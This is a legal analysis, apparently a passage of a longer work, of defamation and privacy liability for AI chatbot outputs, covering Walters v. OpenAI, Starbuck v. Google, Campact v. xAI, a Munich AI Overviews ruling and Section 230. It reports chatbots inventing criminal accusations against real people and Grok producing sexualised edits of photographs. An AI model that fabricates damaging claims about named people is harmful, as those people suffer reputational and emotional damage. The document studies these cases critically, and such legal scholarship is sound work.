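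The words "intentionally or by a negligent act" concern how the statement reached the reader, not whether the speaker knew it was false. A man who keeps a defamatory note in his desk has not published it if someone unexpectedly finds it, but he has if he carelessly leaves it where others can see it. A chatbot's answer to a requester easily meets this test, since the company built the service to deliver answers. Negligence could matter for shared chats that search engines exposed. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about himself, gets a false accusation, and makes a link for his own use. By analogy with the note in the desk, there is no publication until a stranger finds the page, and then a court would have to decide whose carelessness put it there.

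The Volokh Conspiracy argues that defamation law has always covered statements made to one person. It is replying to people who say chatbot answers are not published, because each one goes to a single user and the wording varies. The reply seems right, since someone who accuses a neighbour of theft in letters to ten people, each letter worded differently, has published all ten.

### Walters v. OpenAI

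A Georgia trial court issued the first American ruling on the merits of such a claim in May 2025. The case concerned a private chat with one reader, and the judge relied on the details of the exchange. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the exchange using the chat logs.

On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits the gun-rights website AmmoLand.com, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, on whose board he sat, had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT correctly summarised the parts of the complaint that he pasted in. He then started a new chat and gave it only a link. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but when he pasted the link again, it summarised an imaginary case about embezzlement from the foundation. On the next try it named Riehl's friend Mark Walters, a nationally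 syndicated radio host, as the defendant.

Riehl looked for news of the accusation and found none. The case number ChatGPT gave him belonged to an unrelated case, and the head of the foundation told him the story was "completely made up". Riehl never repeated it as true. The next day he and Walters each typed in the same prompts, and neither could get ChatGPT to repeat the mistake.

Walters sued, and Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI, ending the case without a trial because the evidence could not support the claim. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), describes three separate grounds for the ruling.

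The first concerned the output's meaning. In Georgia a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Cason applied this test to a reasonable reader in Riehl's position. Riehl had seen a warning below the text box that ChatGPT could be wrong about people. He had also received replies that ChatGPT could not open the link and had no information from after September 2021, and he had the real complaint. Cason added that Riehl had not believed the output, which under Georgia law also counted against Walters.

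OpenAI's brief presents Riehl as recognizing the mistake instantly, but the company acknowledges in a footnote that at one point he suspected ChatGPT had found a different lawsuit against Walters, in files that weren't publicly accessible online. According to Cason's order, Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the output was untrue. He may have thought for part of that time that it had some basis, and the case would have been closer if he had stopped checking.

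The second ground was fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently in OpenAI's position. He argued that releasing a product known to make things up was negligent. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it was, which is strict liability, not negligence. Cason also found that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, because his radio audience was, by his own estimate, 1.2 million per quarter-hour. Walters therefore had to show actual malice. According to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false.

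The third was damages. Walters said in his deposition that the output had not harmed him. Courts sometimes presume harm when a statement accuses someone of a crime, but his testimony rebutted that presumption. He could not get punitive damages because Georgia requires plaintiffs to request a correction first, and he never asked OpenAI for one.

Publication was not among the grounds, although some accounts could suggest it was. The ABA Journal, for example, mentions that Riehl "never published the information". This is true in the everyday sense of the word, but under defamation law the communication to a third party happened when ChatGPT answered Riehl, whatever he did next.

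OpenAI disputed publication when it asked Cason to dismiss the complaint. Walters's lawyers responded, in a brief quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, that in Georgia a libel is published once it reaches anyone other than its subject. Cason let the case continue in January 2024. MediaPost's *OpenAI Must Face Libel Suit Over Chatbot Fabrication, Judge Rules* reported that the judge gave no reasons beyond having reviewed the file and the law, so we can't tell from the ruling what Cason thought of the publication argument. In its later brief for summary judgment, OpenAI argued about meaning, fault and damages but made no separate argument about publication. *Walters* is therefore not authority for the idea that a private chat can't defame anyone.

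The ruling is a weak guide to stronger cases. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, called the lawsuit terrible and said it offered only limited lessons. The reader was an expert on the subject he asked about and knew the accused man, who said he was unharmed. The ruling also came from a trial court in one Georgia county, so it doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

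### Starbuck v. Google

A Delaware judge addressed publication directly in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, had sued Google over 22 statements that its AI tools generated between August and October 2025. They included false claims that he had sexually assaulted women, had a criminal record and had joined the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that Starbuck had not said who received the statements. Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss it in an opinion of 24 July 2026.

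Adams ruled on a motion to dismiss, before either side had produced evidence. At that stage, the judge had to accept Starbuck's factual claims as true and draw reasonable inferences in his favour. In Delaware, a complaint survives if success is possible, even if it isn't probable. Google also agreed to assume, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory. Adams decided only that Starbuck could go on to look for evidence.

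Starbuck said that Google's own AI had admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams reasoned that if this figure might be true, many people other than Starbuck had received something false about him. Someone must also have received the 22 statements in the lawsuit. That could have been Starbuck alone, questioning the AI about himself, but the judge had to prefer the inference that favored Starbuck. So at least some of the 2.8 million users had presumably received at least some of the 22 statements.

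Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a chatbot he accused of constantly lying. The objection is a good one, because a chatbot asked how many people it has misled may well make up a number, as it does other facts, and would need access to usage records to answer properly. Adams ruled only that nobody could exclude the possibility at this stage, and warned that Starbuck might find it hard to prove who received the statements.

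The complaint also described two actual readers. In 2025 a woman asked Starbuck about assault allegations she had seen in a Google AI tool, and another person believed that Starbuck had taken part in the Capitol riot because of Google's AI. Adams held that Starbuck did not have to name them yet, though Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged that they would eventually have to give evidence. These two people may matter more than the 2.8 million, since a court can ask them what they read and when.

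Google relied on *Walters* to argue that the readers had to believe what they read. Adams answered that Delaware law has no such requirement. The plaintiff must show that a third party would understand the statement as defamatory, but need not show that anyone did. If a woman reads that her neighbour is a rapist and decides it is probably nonsense, her disbelief could defeat his claim in Georgia but not in Delaware, though it would still affect how much harm he could prove.

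The complaint did not mention Google's disclaimers, and Judge Adams declined to accept Google's account of them without a fuller record. With no evidence about the disclaimers, the judge could not tell what they said, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. In *Walters*, by contrast, the parties had already questioned witnesses and produced the screens that Riehl saw. A disclaimer could still defeat Starbuck's claim later in the case.

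In a footnote, Adams cited a federal appeals court's observation that a plaintiff doesn't have to plead that somebody read an article in a circulated newspaper or magazine, because courts presume somebody did. Adams used this to answer Google's demand for details about each reader, which a plaintiff could not provide when thousands or millions of people have seen a statement. Adams did not address in the opinion whether a chatbot's private answers, or its posts in a thread, count as a circulated periodical.

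### What a public post makes easier to prove

The presumption fits a public thread better than a private chat. Walters could show what ChatGPT had written because his friend was the reader, while Starbuck still has to find someone who read the statements about him. A person accused in a public @grok reply can point to a post with a time and a view count. Adams cited, among other cases, one from Tennessee in which a federal judge let a defamation claim proceed because the plaintiff alleged that the statements had been posted on social media.

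The comparison with a newspaper is limited, though, because a newspaper has subscribers, whereas most Grok replies get very few views. Some of those views could come from the requester, or from the target herself, who doesn't count as a third party. A company could reasonably argue that a court shouldn't presume that a third party read a reply hardly anyone opened. But the target needs only one such reader, and a single hostile response from a stranger would show that there was one.

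It can also be unclear how a statement in a private chat came about. A person who asks a chatbot about himself learns what it tends to write, but answers that only he receives are not publications. If he asks in a public thread, other people receive the answer too, but the company could argue that he invited it.

### Disclaimers and the reader they reach

Walters lost mostly because of facts about Riehl, few of which would be true of someone who comes across an accusation in a thread. That reader probably doesn't have the court file, and may not have seen the chatbot's warnings or the exchange that led to the answer.

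OpenAI's brief cited several cases in which cautionary language made a statement non-defamatory. In two of them, the caution was part of the statement, so readers could not see the accusation without it. One publication was full of phrases such as "we believe" and "could", and the other contained a disclaimer about its accuracy. A warning in a chat window works similarly for the person using that window, but not for someone who reads a copy elsewhere. A company could put the warning in each public reply, but the same warning under every answer would give readers little reason to doubt one answer more than another.

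Walters's lawyers objected to the idea that disclaimers could protect OpenAI, comparing the company to a gossip who says "Now this may not be true, but…" before repeating a rumour. Cason was not persuaded, at least for a reader as well placed as Riehl to doubt the output. According to Goldman's blog, lawsuits of this kind would be pointless if general disclaimers were enough on their own.

The company has arguments on its side too. Most people now know that chatbots make mistakes, and readers of a thread can see that the statement came from one. Other users may also have replied that it is wrong. But companies market these tools as accurate research assistants, and Inforrm, a British blog about media law, points out that the more people trust them, the harder it is to argue that no reasonable reader would take their answers as fact. A disclaimer will probably protect a company less in a thread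 than in a chat, but no court has yet compared the two.

According to Quinn Emanuel, a woman who sued xAI in January 2026 claims, among other things, that Grok's images defamed her by giving the false impression that someone had photographed her in revealing clothing. Her claim is probably stronger for copies that circulate without the request for the edit, because viewers who see the request are unlikely to take the picture as a statement of fact about her.

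### Fault after a complaint

A complaint can give a company knowledge it lacked when its model first produced a falsehood. Starbuck tagged Google and its executives on X in December 2023 and February 2024. An employee who tried to help him wrote that she had been unsuccessful and had resigned. His lawsuit says Google's legal department received letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 statements came on 14 August.

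Adams had not seen the letters but accepted that they might have identified the same false claims and reached the people responsible for Google's AI. If so, Google may have known about the problem and let it continue, which can be evidence of actual malice. Starbuck had brought a similar case against Meta, which settled in August 2025 and reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant.

The timing matters because, as Quinn Emanuel explains, courts usually measure fault at the moment of publication, so a later complaint doesn't show what the company knew when it published. With a private chatbot, each new answer is a new communication, so a complaint can affect the company's liability for later answers. But the next answer may be worded differently or be about something else, and the company has to change how the model behaves. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could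 have fixed the problem, but Adams did not require that.

A public reply stays in the thread after its target complains. The target can send the company a link to it, and the company can delete it without changing the model. The second part of Section 577 seems relevant. It makes a person liable for continued publication if he knows that defamatory matter is on display on property he controls and unreasonably fails to remove it. The traditional example is a bar owner who leaves an insulting message on the washroom wall. One could reasonably argue that a company that leaves up its bot's false accusation is in the same position. But the rule concerns land and physical objects, so applying it to a post on X is an inference.

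### Damages and repetition

States differ on whether a plaintiff has to prove harm. Delaware does not require proof of financial loss for certain categories of statement. Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, does not allow courts to presume damages, but it accepts humiliation or emotional distress as harm. Adams did not have to choose between the two states' rules, because Starbuck had described his fear that someone would attack him or his family. If a false statement involves a matter of public concern, even a private plaintiff may need to show actual malice to get presumed damages.

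Losses that can be traced to the statement therefore help a plaintiff. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears with search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued it. The company claims between $110 million and $210 million in losses, although it has documented cancellations worth only hundreds of thousands of dollars. In January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts. An AI Overview falls between a private chat and a thread, since each person sees it on their own screen but anyone who searches for the company might get the same false claim.

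The size of the audience matters more in England, where the Defamation Act 2013 requires a claimant to show that a statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. Inforrm thinks that someone in Walters's position would struggle to show this when the only reader did not believe the accusation.

A statement can also do harm when its first reader passes it on. People who repeat a defamatory statement can generally be liable for it themselves. AEI observes that if Riehl had printed the accusation, Walters would have had a better chance against the newspaper than against OpenAI. Quinn Emanuel adds that a chat log would help in such a case, because it records what the user asked, what warnings he received and what he did next.

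An answer in a private chat spreads only if the requester repeats it, but any reader of a public thread can repost or photograph it, as users did when Grok named the wrong man after Charlie Kirk's death. Under section 576 of the Restatement, the original speaker can be responsible for harm from repetition that was reasonably to be expected, and the operator of a social network would probably struggle to argue that it did not expect reposts. However, a large audience doesn't usually produce a separate lawsuit for each reader, because most states treat one edition of a newspaper as a single publication, and courts have extended this rule to web pages.

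### Why the privacy torts need a larger audience

Two related claims, *false light* and *disclosure of private facts*, do require *publicity* under sections 652E and 652D of the Restatement. Publicity means telling the public at large, or so many people that the matter is "substantially certain to become one of public knowledge". False light covers misleading portrayals of someone that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, and disclosure of private facts covers revealing true information about someone that others have no legitimate reason to know.

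A false accusation in a private chat can therefore be defamation without being false light. If a chatbot correctly tells one user about a stranger's abortion, a defamation claim is likely to fail because the statement is true, and a disclosure claim is likely to fail because one reader isn't publicity. The same answer in a public thread could support a disclosure claim. When information is true but private, the target may therefore have a claim only if the output is public.

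The Volokh Conspiracy argues that private answers could add up to publicity if enough people receive them. People also read a website one at a time, on different days, yet few would deny that it is public. Similarly, under copyright law, a performance can be public even if audience members receive it separately. On this view, if Google's AI had told 2.8 million people the same false thing about Starbuck, it would have given the claim publicity without posting it anywhere. The argument is sensible, but it is weaker if each person received a different falsehood.

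It is less clear whether a public reply that few people read counts as publicity. The Restatement's comments treat even a newspaper with a small circulation as giving publicity, which suggests that the test is whether the statement was open to the public. A defendant would argue that a reply with 20 views was never going to become public knowledge. Fake sexual pictures are a poor fit for a claim of disclosure of private facts because they reveal nothing true, so a target would more naturally claim false light, which not every state recognises.

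### One accusation, three audiences

Suppose a model writes that a nurse stole drugs from her hospital and that a court convicted her. She is a private person with no criminal record. In the first version, she asks about herself in a private chat and only she sees the answer. In the second, her neighbour asks and gets the same answer. In the third, a stranger tags a chatbot under her post, and it repeats the claim in a public reply that gets 20,000 views. This example assumes that the AI company counts as the speaker.

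| What she must show | Only the nurse sees it | One neighbour sees it | A reply with 20,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | No (settled) | Yes; the rule is settled, and applying it to a chatbot is a strong inference | Yes, if anyone else read it (settled); a court may presume that someone did (inference) |
| A false statement of fact about her | Yes, but she has no claim without publication (settled) | Depends on what he knew and which warnings he saw (as in *Walters*) | Warnings shown elsewhere should count for less (inference) |
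| Fault | Not reached | Generally negligence (settled) | The same standard (settled); posting without a check may help to prove it (inference) |
| Harm | None to her reputation (settled) | Possibly very little; some states presume it (settled, but varies) | Easier to find people who acted on it (inference) |
| Publicity, for false light | No (settled) | No (settled) | Very probably (inference) |

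In the first version, she may be badly shaken, and she has good reason to worry about what the chatbot tells other people, but her reputation hasn't changed. If she shows the answer to a friend, she has communicated it herself, and courts generally don't hold the original speaker responsible for that.

The neighbour is a more ordinary reader than Riehl because he doesn't work at the hospital and has no court file to check. If he believes the answer and stops letting her look after his children, she has a reader who took it as fact and a loss she can describe. If he doesn't believe it and tells her about it, she probably loses in a state that follows the reasoning in *Walters*. In Delaware his disbelief would not end the claim, but she would have little harm to show. Either way, her case depends on his testimony, which he may not want to give.

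Fault would be the hardest part for the nurse to prove in the second version. Walters lost partly because he had no evidence of what a careful company would have done, so she would need an expert to explain how the developer could have prevented the error. In the third version she could also make a simpler argument that a careful publisher has someone check before it accuses a named private person of a crime in front of strangers. A jury might find that persuasive. The company would reply that nobody can check millions of automatic answers by hand, and she would respond that it chose to post them automatically.

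She would also want to know which post the 20,000 views belong to, since X counts views separately for each post. If they belong to the opening post, only a few dozen people may have seen the accusation in the reply. That would still be publication, but it would weaken her case on harm and make publicity easier to dispute. If they belong to the reply, some may be repeat visits or people scrolling past. The most useful evidence would be a reader she can name, such as a manager at the hospital who saw the reply and suspended her.

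## Who counts as the author of a posted output

The nurse in the earlier example can sue the AI company only if the company counts as the speaker. If the speaker is the stranger who tagged the chatbot, she has to sue him, and she may not know who he is. Lawyers and courts have proposed four answers to the question of who is speaking: the company, the requester using the chatbot as a tool, both, or nobody.

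Knowing how the software works doesn't settle who counts as the author of an output. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* summarises an essay by Margot Kaminski and Meg Leta Jones, who map the ways of attributing an output to the tool, the user or the developer. Each attribution makes someone different liable and serves different values, so they think the legal community should choose the values first. In litigation, companies and governments have tended to pick whichever attribution helps their case.

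### The requester as author

When Mark Walters sued OpenAI over a false accusation in a private chat, the company argued that ChatGPT was "a private drafting tool" that helps users write content they own. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024) explains that OpenAI relied on its terms of use, which give users the rights to their outputs and make users responsible for them. On this view, ChatGPT's answer was only a draft that nobody had published. The judge never gave a reasoned answer to this argument.

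Treating the user as the author works for some requests. Someone who asks for a cover letter gives instructions, reads the draft and decides whether to send it. But Frederick Riehl, the editor who received the accusation, had asked what a lawsuit was about. He was looking for information, and his only contribution to the accusation was a question about something else. The terms of use are also a contract between OpenAI and its users, and Walters, the person accused, had not agreed to hold Riehl responsible for what ChatGPT wrote.

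The argument that the requester is the author is much weaker for a public reply. Someone who asks Grok for a reply on X never sees a draft, can't edit the reply, and doesn't control the account that posts it. The company's terms could still give the requester ownership of the words, but readers of the thread would see those words under Grok's name.

X and xAI argue instead that users are responsible for what they generate, mainly in the context of illegal images. In January 2026, Musk warned that people who request such images would be treated like people who upload them. In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had used Grok to make sexual images of children. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, this was the company's first such lawsuit against a user, and it came while other people were suing xAI on the theory that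 the company was responsible. In a lawsuit against a state ban on tools that undress people in photographs, xAI also described the output of its image generator, Grok Imagine, as "images and videos that users create", a phrase quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

Musk's comparison with uploading is imperfect, because someone who uploads a picture has already seen it. The difference hardly matters when a man asks Grok to undress a woman, since he wanted the result and should answer for it. But that doesn't relieve the company of responsibility for making and posting the picture, because two parties can be liable for the same harm. The comparison is worse for false statements, because users who asked Grok who had shot Charlie Kirk did not want the wrong name and could not have known they would get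 one.

A Munich court took a middle position in a 2025 copyright case about a language model. According to the headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's official law database, the operators are liable for infringing outputs because they control what the model produces. Control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but a simple prompt isn't enough. The case is under appeal, but the distinction seems sensible for defamation too. A user who spends ten posts coaxing Grok into accusing a neighbour does far more to create the accusation than one who asks "is this true?"

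### The idea that nobody speaks

This answer comes up mostly in disputes about free speech. In a lawsuit over a suicide, the chatbot company Character.AI and its co-defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's outputs. Judge Anne Conway responded early in the case that they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", Futurism reported. Conway was considering whether the Constitution protects such outputs, a separate question from whether a company can defame someone with them.

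Veronica Arias, another scholar covered by The Regulatory Review, argues that a generative AI company can't be a speaker because all the content comes from third parties. If courts accepted this in defamation cases, a person whom Grok falsely accused of murder might have nobody to sue over the statement. This is why most plaintiffs want courts to treat the company as the speaker, although they could try to sue over the product's design instead.

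To defend Minnesota's ban on AI nudification, the state's lawyers argued that Grok Imagine is a tool, that only its users create speech, and that xAI therefore has no free-speech interest. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that the judge, without deciding the First Amendment question, refused to block the law because xAI had not shown immediate, irreparable harm. A federal appeals court has put the law on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. The state's argument could weaken a woman's case against xAI over a fake picture, because if only users create the content, xAI has a better claim to immunity as an intermediary.

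### Campact v. xAI

A German court has ruled on who is responsible for a public reply by Grok. On 6 August 2025, the @grok account answered a German-speaking user with a list of institutions it described as heavily dependent on state funding. Most were environmental groups, but the list also included Campact, an association that runs political campaigns, with the note "high share from federal funds; politically active". The reply cited the news programme Tagesschau and parliamentary reports.

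Campact denies receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. It learned of the claim because the exchange was public on X, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*. It went to the Hamburg Regional Court (Landgericht, or LG), which granted an interim injunction on 23 September 2025 in case 324 O 461/25. The judges decided without an oral hearing, partly because the post was still up, so the violation was continuing. xAI faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

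The judges in LG Hamburg (2025) held that an average reader would understand the post as a factual claim that Campact receives public money. They rejected the idea that readers would discount the claim because an AI had written it. They noted that Grok itself describes its statements as based on facts, so users will give them particular weight.

The judges then held xAI responsible as the operator of the account, because it had "at any rate" adopted the statements as its own by presenting them there. The phrase "at any rate" suggests that the judges saw no need to decide whether xAI had been the author from the start. Displaying Grok's words on the company's account was enough, even if they had originally been somebody else's.

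The ruling has limited weight as a precedent. Because the claim could damage Campact's reputation, xAI had to show that it was true. xAI had a chance to respond but offered nothing on that point, so the judges treated the claim as false for these proceedings. The order also doesn't mention any argument from xAI about authorship, and a court that heard a full defence might reason differently. No later ruling in the case appears to have been published, and whether the order became final is unclear.

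The order's scope is also uncertain. It prohibits the statement "as happened" in that reply on @grok, so it may not cover the same statement in a private chat. However, heise online's *LG Hamburg* reported more broadly that xAI must ensure that its AI no longer makes the claim.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

In May 2026 a Munich court reached a similar result in a case that involved no social media account (26 O 869/26). For some searches that included the word "scam", Google's AI Overviews associated a publishing house and its subsidiary with dubious practices and subscription traps. The system had confused them with unrelated companies.

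Google argued that it only runs a search engine, which automatically displays other people's information. German courts have long treated search engines leniently on this ground. In 2018 the country's Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine is directly liable only for its own content or for content it has visibly taken responsibility for. Linking to a page doesn't make it directly liable for what the page contains. For other people's content, it has to act only once someone reports an obvious violation.

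The Munich judges held Google directly liable, without requiring that anyone report the overview first. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* sets out their reasons. The overview evaluated the search results in its own words, beginning with a "Yes" to the suggestion of a scam. It arranged the results under headings, and made claims, that appeared in none of the sources. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence what it produced. The judges added that Google could check an overview against its sources, even though it couldn't check every page it links to.

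According to PPC Land, they also reasoned that treating overviews like search results would leave people with no remedy for falsehoods the machine invented. This is a strong point, because the victim of an invented claim has no original website to sue.

The court did not accept that users could protect themselves by following the links. The overview was a complete statement, and nothing in it suggested it might be unreliable. TCI Law notes that Google now puts a small grey warning at the end, though it is unclear from the judgment whether the warning was there at the time. TCI Law also points out that people using a search engine may not have meant to consult an AI, and so may be less alert to mistakes. Many readers of a thread on X are in the same position.

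| | Campact v. xAI, Hamburg | The publishers' case against Google, Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Where the statement appeared | A reply from @grok in a public thread | A summary on the screen of whoever ran the search |
| Why the company was responsible | It displayed the statement on its own account | Its system composed a new statement |
| What the company argued | Nothing on whether the claim was true | That it only displayed third-party information |
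| What the court ordered | An interim injunction | An interim injunction |

Neither court awarded damages, so the rulings show only that a company may have to stop making a claim. The Munich ruling is also provisional, and Xpert.Digital quotes a statement, apparently from Google, saying the company disagreed with it and planned to appeal. Other German judges may not follow it. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) compares it with a Berlin decision from a few days later as part of an emerging debate. The law firm SKW Schwarz also describes two German decisions that take different approaches to AI outputs. In the firm's reading, the provider is liable as an author when people understand the output as the provider's own statement.

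TCI Law makes the practical objection that if Google were liable without prior warning, its safest response would be to stop its AI from generating anything negative about anyone, including a warning to a worried user that an email looks like a phishing attempt. The objection has some force, though Google was able to stop the disputed claims from appearing after the publishers complained.

### Section 230 step by step

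In the United States, an AI company can raise Section 230 as a defence which, if it succeeds, ends the case before the court considers adoption. The law, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". A company has to satisfy three conditions to use this defence.

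A defendant claiming immunity under Section 230 must first provide or use an interactive computer service. X clearly provides one, and the lawyer Louis Shaheen argues that generative AI services do too, according to a summary of his article in The Regulatory Review. The law also covers users, so someone who reposts a false reply from Grok may have a better claim to immunity than xAI does.

The lawsuit must then treat the company as a publisher or speaker. A defamation claim over a post plainly does this. Some plaintiffs try to avoid it by suing over the product's design.

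Finally, the information must come from someone else, and the dispute over AI is about this requirement. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a post can have two authors. If Grok and the requester created a post together, xAI has no more immunity than if Grok had created it alone.

Villanueva tests Grok's replies against three appeals court decisions, all from before chatbots posted on X. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, the Ninth Circuit held that a website for finding flatmates was not immune for profiles it had helped develop by requiring users to answer discriminatory questions. The site remained immune for an open "Additional Comments" box, because it didn't tell users what to write there. The box where people type requests to Grok looks much like that comments box, and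 X doesn't require anyone to ask for anything illegal. But readers of the Roommates.com comments saw only what users had typed, while readers on X also see the reply Grok generated.

In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group*, the same court protected a social network's recommendations and notifications as neutral tools for passing on what users had written. When X notifies a woman that a stranger has replied to her photograph, it is probably immune under *Dyroff*, even if the reply is abusive. X could make the same argument when Grok merely restates a question or points to other people's reporting, but the argument is weaker when Grok supplies the answer.

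Villanueva finds *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data* more helpful. The defendant allegedly introduced errors when it processed public records, and the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar claims over those errors. The court stressed that courts should examine each piece of information separately. If a user posts a fake war video and Grok generates a reply calling it real, X could be immune for the video but still liable for the reply.

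### The best case for immunity

Shaheen argues from the text of Section 230 that AI companies are immune from liability for their systems' outputs, because courts have generally resolved doubts about the statute in favour of immunity and the outputs originate in what third parties type. Shaheen nonetheless thinks this immunity is harmful, and would give it only to companies that take steps to prevent harm.

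A company could also point to the training data and argue that its chatbot only remixes what other people have written. Daily Journal replies that this argument should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false information didn't exist anywhere until the chatbot produced it. That seems right, though it could be difficult to prove that nobody had ever written something.

The strongest version of the argument would leave training data aside and focus on cases where Grok adds very little. These examples show how it might fare in different situations. The last column is an inference from the decisions above, since no court has ruled on any of the examples.

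| What Grok posts | Where the harmful part came from | xAI's argument for immunity |
|---|---|---|
| A user's accusation, repeated word for word at his request | The user | Fairly strong |
| An accurate summary of another account's false post, credited to it | The other account | Plausible, but weaker if Grok presents the claim as true |
| An accusation that appears in no source | Grok | Weak |
| A sexualised edit of a stranger's photograph | The requester chose the person and the effect, and Grok drew the picture | Weak, though the requester shares the blame |

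After Kirk's death, Grok repeated the fake television station's accusation against a Canadian man. xAI could have argued that the information came from the station's account, and the man could have answered that Grok's reply was a new statement. His argument is stronger if Grok stated the claim without attributing it to that account.

Sexual images are the hardest case for the view that the company is an author, because the requester supplies both the target and the idea. But when someone asks Grok to undress a person, Grok creates the picture, including the nudity that makes it harmful.

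Several people who know Section 230 well doubt that it covers chatbots. According to Reason, they include Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote it. A legislator's later opinion doesn't bind judges, but Cox's makes it harder to argue that Congress meant the law to cover chatbots.

### What American courts have decided

No court has decided whether Section 230 protects a company from liability for its chatbot's reply, public or private. As of August 2026, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) described the treatment of generative AI outputs as an issue of first impression, meaning one without precedent.

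The closest ruling is *Bouck v. Meta*, in which people who had lost money on a Chinese penny stock sued over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates text and images for ads. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) quotes the 24 March decision at length. A Reuters journalist had tested the tool by asking for an ad about making 10% a week, and the tool added lines of its own, including one about people tired of living "paycheck to paycheck".

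Chief Judge Richard Seeborg accepted that Meta's tool would not have written such things without "inspiration from the scammers", but said "that language is still the creation of Meta". The same reasoning would apply to Grok, which also writes nothing in a thread until somebody asks, and equally to private answers.

On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar lawsuit over Meta's algorithms spreading the ads. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that Meta was immune for spreading what the scammers had written. In the other case, Meta lost its immunity for now because it had allegedly helped write the ads, and the size of their audience was irrelevant.

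*Bouck* is only a first step, because Seeborg had to assume that the allegations were true. In June he dismissed the case on other grounds. The plaintiffs had defeated the immunity defence by arguing that Meta helped write the false statements, but if it had, their claims belonged under federal securities law, and a federal statute barred the plaintiffs from bringing them under state law. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call the March ruling unprecedented, although Seeborg relied on *Forrest v. Meta*, a 2024 decision in which another judge let a claim over Meta's ad tools proceed.

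In other decisions, Section 230 still protected platforms. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a judge held that a platform doesn't lose immunity by using AI to moderate posts. In a case that The Volokh Conspiracy discussed in February 2026, users themselves had posted intimate images on X, and the plaintiff could not avoid Section 230 by calling the images intellectual property. A company is in a much stronger legal position when it hosts such images than when its model generates them.

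Some AI companies may doubt that a Section 230 defence would work. Character.AI did not raise it in the litigation against the company, and a commentator quoted by Fortune (2025) read this as a sign that the company recognised the defence probably isn't valid for chatbots. That reading may be too strong, since defendants can omit an argument for tactical reasons. Judge Adams let *Starbuck v. Google* continue on ordinary defamation principles and left the AI-specific questions for later (Claims Journal, 2026).

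The Grok lawsuits could settle who counts as the author, but they are moving slowly. The influencer Ashley St. Clair argues in her complaint that "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation", as quoted by The Verge Today. By July 2026 her case was being transferred to a court in Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes a similar dispute over where to hear a proposed class action. Virginia and Oregon sued in November, and Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026) reported on 2 December that neither case had been resolved.

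A decision from an appeals court may take longer still. On 10 August a Ninth Circuit panel dismissed appeals that Meta had brought as soon as it was denied immunity. Judge Nguyen (2026) explained in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that the panel had no jurisdiction to hear them at that stage. An AI company that loses on Section 230 in California will therefore usually have to keep defending the lawsuit before it can appeal.

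Villanueva suggests avoiding the dispute over authorship by turning to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deceptive business practices, including the way a company presents its own product. If X implies that Grok can reliably verify a post, X creates that impression, regardless of who counts as the author of Grok's reply. In 2025 the FTC challenged a seller's claims about the accuracy of an AI detection tool. But the agency has set aside an earlier AI judgment because it burdened innovation. An FTC case also wouldn't clear the name of someone Grok had falsely accused.

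### Why posting and writing raise separate questions

Posting an answer from the company's own account is good evidence that the company has adopted it, and the Hamburg judges required no other evidence. If Grok had given the same list to one user in a private chat, the judges could not have relied on the account display, and Campact would probably never have heard about the list.

Section 230 immunity depends on who wrote the answer, and the model writes it in private chats as well as public posts. Only one person read ChatGPT's accusation against Walters, but no third party had written it. Moving all of Grok's replies into private chats would weaken the argument that xAI had adopted them, but it would not improve xAI's claim to immunity.

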